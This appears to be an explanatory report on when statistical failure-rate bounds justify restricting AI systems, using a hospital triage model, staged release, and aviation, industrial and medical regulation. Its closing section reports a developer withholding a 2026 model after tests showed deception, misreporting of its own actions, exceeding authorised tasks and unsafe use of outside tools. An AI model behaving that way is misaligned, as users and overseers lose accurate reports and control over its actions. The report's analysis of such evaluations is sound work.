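Suppose clinicians working alone wrongly clear 3 in 10,000 patients. A model with three failures in 30,000 tests has an upper bound of 2.6 in 10,000 on its failure rate, so it does better than the clinicians, even though the hospital can't certify it. Among 73,000 patients a year, the clinicians would wrongly clear about 22 and the model between 2 and 19. A hospital that restricted this model because it lacked a certificate would probably harm more patients than one that used it.

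Even ten failures show only that the model exceeds the required failure rate. They don't show whether it fails more often than the clinicians, because the range for its failure rate, 1.8 to 5.7 in 10,000, includes their rate of 3.

The hospital also needs evidence for the clinicians' failure rate. If that rate came from nine failures in another 30,000 cases, the hospital would be comparing nine failures with the model's three. If the model and the clinicians were equally reliable and had 12 failures between them, a split at least this favourable to the model would occur about 7% of the time, so the hospital couldn't claim 95% confidence that the model is better.

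### Conditions for a restriction

A bound is a good reason to restrict a use if:

- the people affected by the decision agree on what counts as a failure and how much harm it does;
- the required rate reflects what would replace the system;
- the assumptions behind the bound hold in the intended use;
- the same reasoning would not condemn every system, people included;
- the restriction covers only the uses where the bound fails;
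- whoever imposes the restriction states what evidence would lift it.

The definition of failure matters because failures differ in severity. Suppose only one of the ten patients in the failed test suffered lasting harm. The lower bound on the rate of lasting harm would be 0.02 in 10,000, far too low to show that such harm happens too often. Civil aviation sets different limits for different severities. Pai's sign detector only supplements pilots who are already watching for signs, so the safety assessment rates the loss of its warning as minor. Guidance allows minor failures up to once in 1,000 flight hours, a million times as often as catastrophic ones.

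A required failure rate can reasonably be stricter than the rate of whatever the system would replace, because a fault in one widely used model recurs at every hospital that uses it, while clinicians make different mistakes. But a stricter requirement can also lead to more failures. If the model's true rate is 2 in 10,000 and the hospital restricts it, relying instead on clinicians who fail on 3 in 10,000, it accepts about seven extra failures a year and should be able to explain what it gains in return.

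Lower bounds on failure rates rely on assumptions, which hospitals often check less carefully than the assumptions behind favourable results. Ten failures show that the model fails too often across the three tested hospitals combined. But if results cluster as strongly as in the earlier example, where 30,000 cases gave about as much information as 2,700 independent ones, the lower bound for a wider population of hospitals falls from 1.8 to roughly 0.1 in 10,000. A fourth hospital therefore couldn't use the ten failures as proof that the model would fail too often there.

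Some assumptions can't be verified in advance. The National Academies report gives the example of a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers test it on unfamiliar inputs they have already collected, but they can't check before release whether these resemble the ones the detector will receive in use.

The hospital can check whether an argument would rule out every system by applying it to the clinicians too. Suppose someone objects that future patients might differ from the tested ones by a total variation distance of 0.01. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.01% for a model that passed all 30,000 tests (see the section on distribution shift), and to 1.03% for clinicians who fail on 3 in 10,000 patients. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer the clinicians. Evidence that clinicians recognise unfamiliar illnesses better than the model does would be a reason, but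 the hospital would have to collect it separately.

### How wide should a restriction be?

In the retirement town, where three patients in ten are over 80, the model fails on 5 in 10,000 of these older patients and 0.5 in 10,000 of the others. The hospital could use the model for everyone, for nobody, or only for patients aged 80 or under, with clinicians assessing the rest. The table shows each option's overall failure rate under two assumptions about the clinicians. Under both assumptions, clinicians fail on 3 in 10,000 patients overall.

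| Policy | Clinicians equally good with all ages | Clinicians fail on 8 in 10,000 patients over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Model for everyone | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Model only for patients up to 80 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Clinicians for everyone | 3 | 3 |

The narrow restriction gives the lowest failure rate if the clinicians are equally good with all ages, but it causes more failures than it prevents if they are much worse with older patients. The hospital therefore has to compare the model with clinicians in the group it wants to exclude, as well as overall.

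Staff must also be able to apply the restriction. They can apply an age limit because age is in every record, but a rule against using the model on "unusual patients" requires a way to identify them. The National Academies report warns that a learned component used to detect when a system has left its intended conditions will make errors of its own.

*CUBICS* (2026) offers a method that suits narrow restrictions. It estimates the failure probability separately for each situation a learned component may face, attaches a measure of confidence to each estimate, and updates both as evidence arrives. An operator could then suspend a car's automation only in heavy rain, for example.

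The hospital should decide in advance what test the model must pass before it lifts a restriction. After ten failures, for example, it could ask the vendor to repair the model and then require at most two failures in 63,000 new cases. Collecting those cases would take 315 days at 200 patients a day, with the model running in the background while clinicians make the decisions. Without such a plan, the vendor doesn't know what to aim for, and a temporary restriction can easily become permanent.

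### When is heterogeneous training data a reason?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues, whose theorem appeared in the previous section, want a moratorium on deploying large models trained mostly on heterogeneous user data. Heterogeneity does not meet two of the conditions as a general reason for restriction. The argument would also count against doctors who trained at several hospitals, because they too learned from heterogeneous cases. A restriction on every use would also cover uses in which the model had passed its tests.

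Sometimes, though, the way the data vary is itself a reason to restrict a use. One example is the code described earlier, which has opposite meanings at two hospitals. If 1 in 1,000 patients have such an ambiguous record and half of them need urgent care, a model that clears them all fails on 5 in 10,000 patients. A hospital can calculate this rate from the records and the model's answers, without a random test. It should not use the model for these patients until their records include the hospital's name.

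Training data from unvetted contributors is another reason to restrict a high-stakes use if outsiders can also choose what the system receives, because tests on ordinary cases don't cover inputs that an attacker designs. This is a strong argument against letting a language model trained on such data act on strangers' emails without supervision. It is a much weaker argument for restricting a triage model if hospitals supplied all the training records and nobody outside them can write to a patient's file.

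In most other cases, differences in failure rates between groups are only a reason to test each group separately. Suppose all ten failures came from one of the three hospitals, which supplied 10,000 of the cases. After correcting for having looked at three hospitals, the lower bound on its failure rate is about 4.5 in 10,000. This is above both the required rate and the clinicians' rate of 3 in 10,000, so the hospital has good grounds to stop using the model. The other two hospitals had no failures, but with the same correction their upper bounds are still 4.1 in 10,000. Their results are inconclusive, so they need more tests rather than a ban based on another hospital's patients.

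The National Academies report similarly concludes that current learned components in general fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. It proposes setting an accuracy target for each scenario, collecting enough training data to reach it, and having a separate team verify the accuracy.

### The cost of waiting

Restricting a system can cause deaths if it is safer than what people use in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the best-known calculation, in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared release policies for self-driving cars in 500 scenarios. In one, cars 10% safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020, became about 90% safer by 2035, and saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which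 saved 580,000 lives by 2070.

Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the near term in most of them. Much of the benefit comes from the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. Kalra herself suggested that the best time for release is probably between the two policies, because a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a self-driving vehicle company and says this did not influence the work.

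The calculation assumes that the cars' safety at release is known, but a regulator has to determine it. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car is safer than a human driver. Showing a 20% improvement in the death rate takes billions of miles of driving, and showing a 10% improvement takes over four times as many. The argument is therefore strong when an upper bound is already below the human rate, as it is for the model with three failures, but much weaker when nobody has a useful upper bound.

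In the triage example, the hospital can compare the failures it would expect from waiting with those it would expect from using the model now. Collecting 30,000 cases takes 150 days, during which clinicians would fail about nine times. If the model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it would fail three times over the same cases, so waiting leads to six more failures. If its true rate is 10 in 10,000, it would fail 30 times, so waiting prevents 21. If these are the only two possibilities, the hospital should wait if it thinks the higher rate has more than a 22% chance of being the true one.

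### Loose bounds and false precision

Critics object that worst-case bounds are often too loose to be meaningful. The National Academies report notes that a model designed to withstand every change in its inputs may be too conservative to perform well. It also notes that existing verification methods can't provide meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A regulator who demanded a tight worst-case bound would therefore ban all foundation models.

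The objection is correct about restrictions that rely only on a loose upper bound, because such a bound leaves a high failure rate possible without showing that the system has one. But it can still justify refusing to rely on the system where failure would be catastrophic and a well-understood alternative exists. It is also the right bound to use when an opponent chooses the inputs, because the opponent will look for the worst case.

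A figure such as 1.8 in 10,000 may also look more exact than it is. If doctors re-examined the ten failures and decided that four of the patients could safely have waited, the remaining six would give a lower bound of 0.87 in 10,000, which would no longer be evidence that the failure rate is too high. If all ten failures happened on one afternoon because of a faulty thermometer, they are closer to one event than ten. The hospital can check both possibilities in a day and should do so before it restricts anything.

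Favourable results need the same scrutiny, because they can depend heavily on the assumption that tests are independent, as Salako and Zhao showed. Evaluators should publish their assumptions with the bound and check whether reasonable changes in them would change the decision. If so, the result should be treated as unsettled.

### Releasing a system in stages

There are often options between full release and none. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), only large-scale use can show with confidence that a self-driving car is safe, but developers can't justify such use without that confidence. The paper proposes relying on a combination of validation, sound engineering, feedback from use and a good safety culture.

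Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast use can grow. They work out how long the system can keep running with, say, a 95% chance of no accident, rather than trying to show that its failure rate is very low. They call this length of time the confidence horizon, and each accident-free period extends it.

The calculation is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only P, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. Let k be the amount of future operation divided by the amount of past operation, and let u be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past operation without an accident. After an accident-free period, the chance of no accident in the future period is

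[P + (1 − P) × u^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P) × u].

The assessor doesn't know u, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. If P is 90% and the system is to run five times as long as it already has, u is about 0.69. A system with such a fault would have about a 69% chance of passing so far, but only about a 16% chance of getting through the next period. The assessed system's probability of getting through the next period, given that it has passed so far, is then 0.911/0.969, or 94%.

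The table shows the prior confidence that the assessor needs.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |

To reach a given confidence in a system over a long period of future operation, an assessor needs to be almost that confident before considering its past operation. When the future period is short, past operation adds much more to the assessor's confidence.

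A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. With k = 5, one accident-free year supports about another year and a half of operation, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, production suddenly quadruples after a fleet has grown steadily for five years. The horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover.

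Few people would believe that a complex learned system has no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues suggest using a very low failure rate instead, as long as the chance of an accident at that rate stays negligible over the period in question. Suppose the hospital is 80% sure that the triage model fails on at most 1 patient in a million, and wants a 90% chance of no failure in each later stage. The table then allows k = 3, and the release could go as follows:

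1. The model assesses 500 patients, and a clinician independently assesses each of them too.
2. If there are no failures, it assesses another 1,500 without the second assessment.
3. If there are still none, it assesses another 6,000.

The first stage relies entirely on the prior belief, so its worst-case chance of a failure is about 20%, which is why clinicians should assess the same patients. The whole process takes 40 days at 200 patients a day. A model that failed on 1% of patients would have less than a 1% chance of passing even the first stage.

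However, completing the stages doesn't certify the model. A run of 8,000 patients without a failure gives an upper bound of 3.7 in 10,000 on the failure rate, and a model at exactly the required rate would complete such a run only 45% of the time. Staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed for certification.

The method also requires that the hospital discover failures before it moves to the next stage, and that the early patients resemble the later ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's operation to predict operation in winter. A single accident destroys all the confidence the method has built up. They therefore recommend it throughout the life of simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines, but only for the early operation of cars sold to the public, because those cars will have some accidents even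 if they are acceptably safe.

Evidence carries over only partly when the setting changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle moves from a setting where 14% of scenarios are adverse to one where 9% are. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting and none in the old, the worst-case confidence that the vehicle meets the required rate is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9%.

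### What the rules require

Numerical limits on failure rates are common for equipment but rare for software. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in many industries, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only on rare demands, the lowest level allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100. Level 4, the highest, requires fewer than 1 in 10,000, which is the bound Salako and Zhao use for a reactor protection system.

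The triage model's required rate only seems to match the highest level, because the model assesses patients continuously, and for continuous use the standard counts dangerous failures per hour. At 200 patients a day, 1 failure in 10,000 patients is about 80 failures in 100,000 hours. Even the lowest level allows only 1 failure in that time. The standard also applies its numbers mainly to random hardware failures. For software, it prescribes development techniques that become more demanding at each level.

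Civil aviation makes the same division. American and European regulators limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours but don't ask for statistical proof that software meets this limit. Bishop and colleagues consider the approach of Britain's nuclear regulator more realistic. It asks for evidence of good development and, separately, independent checks that include statistical testing. But the systems it reviews usually have less demanding targets, because each is only one of several layers of protection.

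Pai reports that industry guidelines for learned components in aircraft are still in preparation. Some regulatory publications propose linking a model's performance to numerical safety limits, but current guidance doesn't explain how to derive one from the other.

Two guidance documents on machine learning in medical devices set no maximum failure rate and leave manufacturers to choose their own limits. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, the British regulator and Health Canada published joint principles that call for representative data, test sets separate from the training data, and monitoring after release. In December 2024, the US agency finalised guidance that lets a manufacturer get advance approval for planned changes to a model if it specifies how it will test them and what results it will accept.

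The European Union's AI Act classes emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define beforehand. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. The Act gives no figure for any of these requirements. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices.

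| Rules | Numerical limit on failures | Treatment of software or learned components |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes, at four levels | Development techniques for each level |
| Civil aviation | Yes, by severity | Development procedures, with guidelines for learned components in preparation |
| US medical-device guidance | No | Manufacturer proposes tests and acceptance criteria |
| EU AI Act | No | Provider defines thresholds and states the accuracy |

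A hospital that wants a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a triage model will therefore have to write it into its own contract with the vendor.

### A model withheld in 2026

Developers also restrict models without a numerical limit. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at finishing tasks but sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

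Neither account gives a failure rate, a required rate or a number of tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said only that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's bar. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests showed that the model failed too often or didn't settle whether it did.

The decision still meets some of the conditions for a good restriction. OpenAI named the kinds of failure and compared the model with its predecessor, which is roughly what users would have instead. Users also lose little if a developer withholds a new version while the older one remains available, so the developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a regulator would need to ban a system with no substitute. But OpenAI has not publicly said what result would allow a release. Digital Trends reports only that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the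 underlying model.
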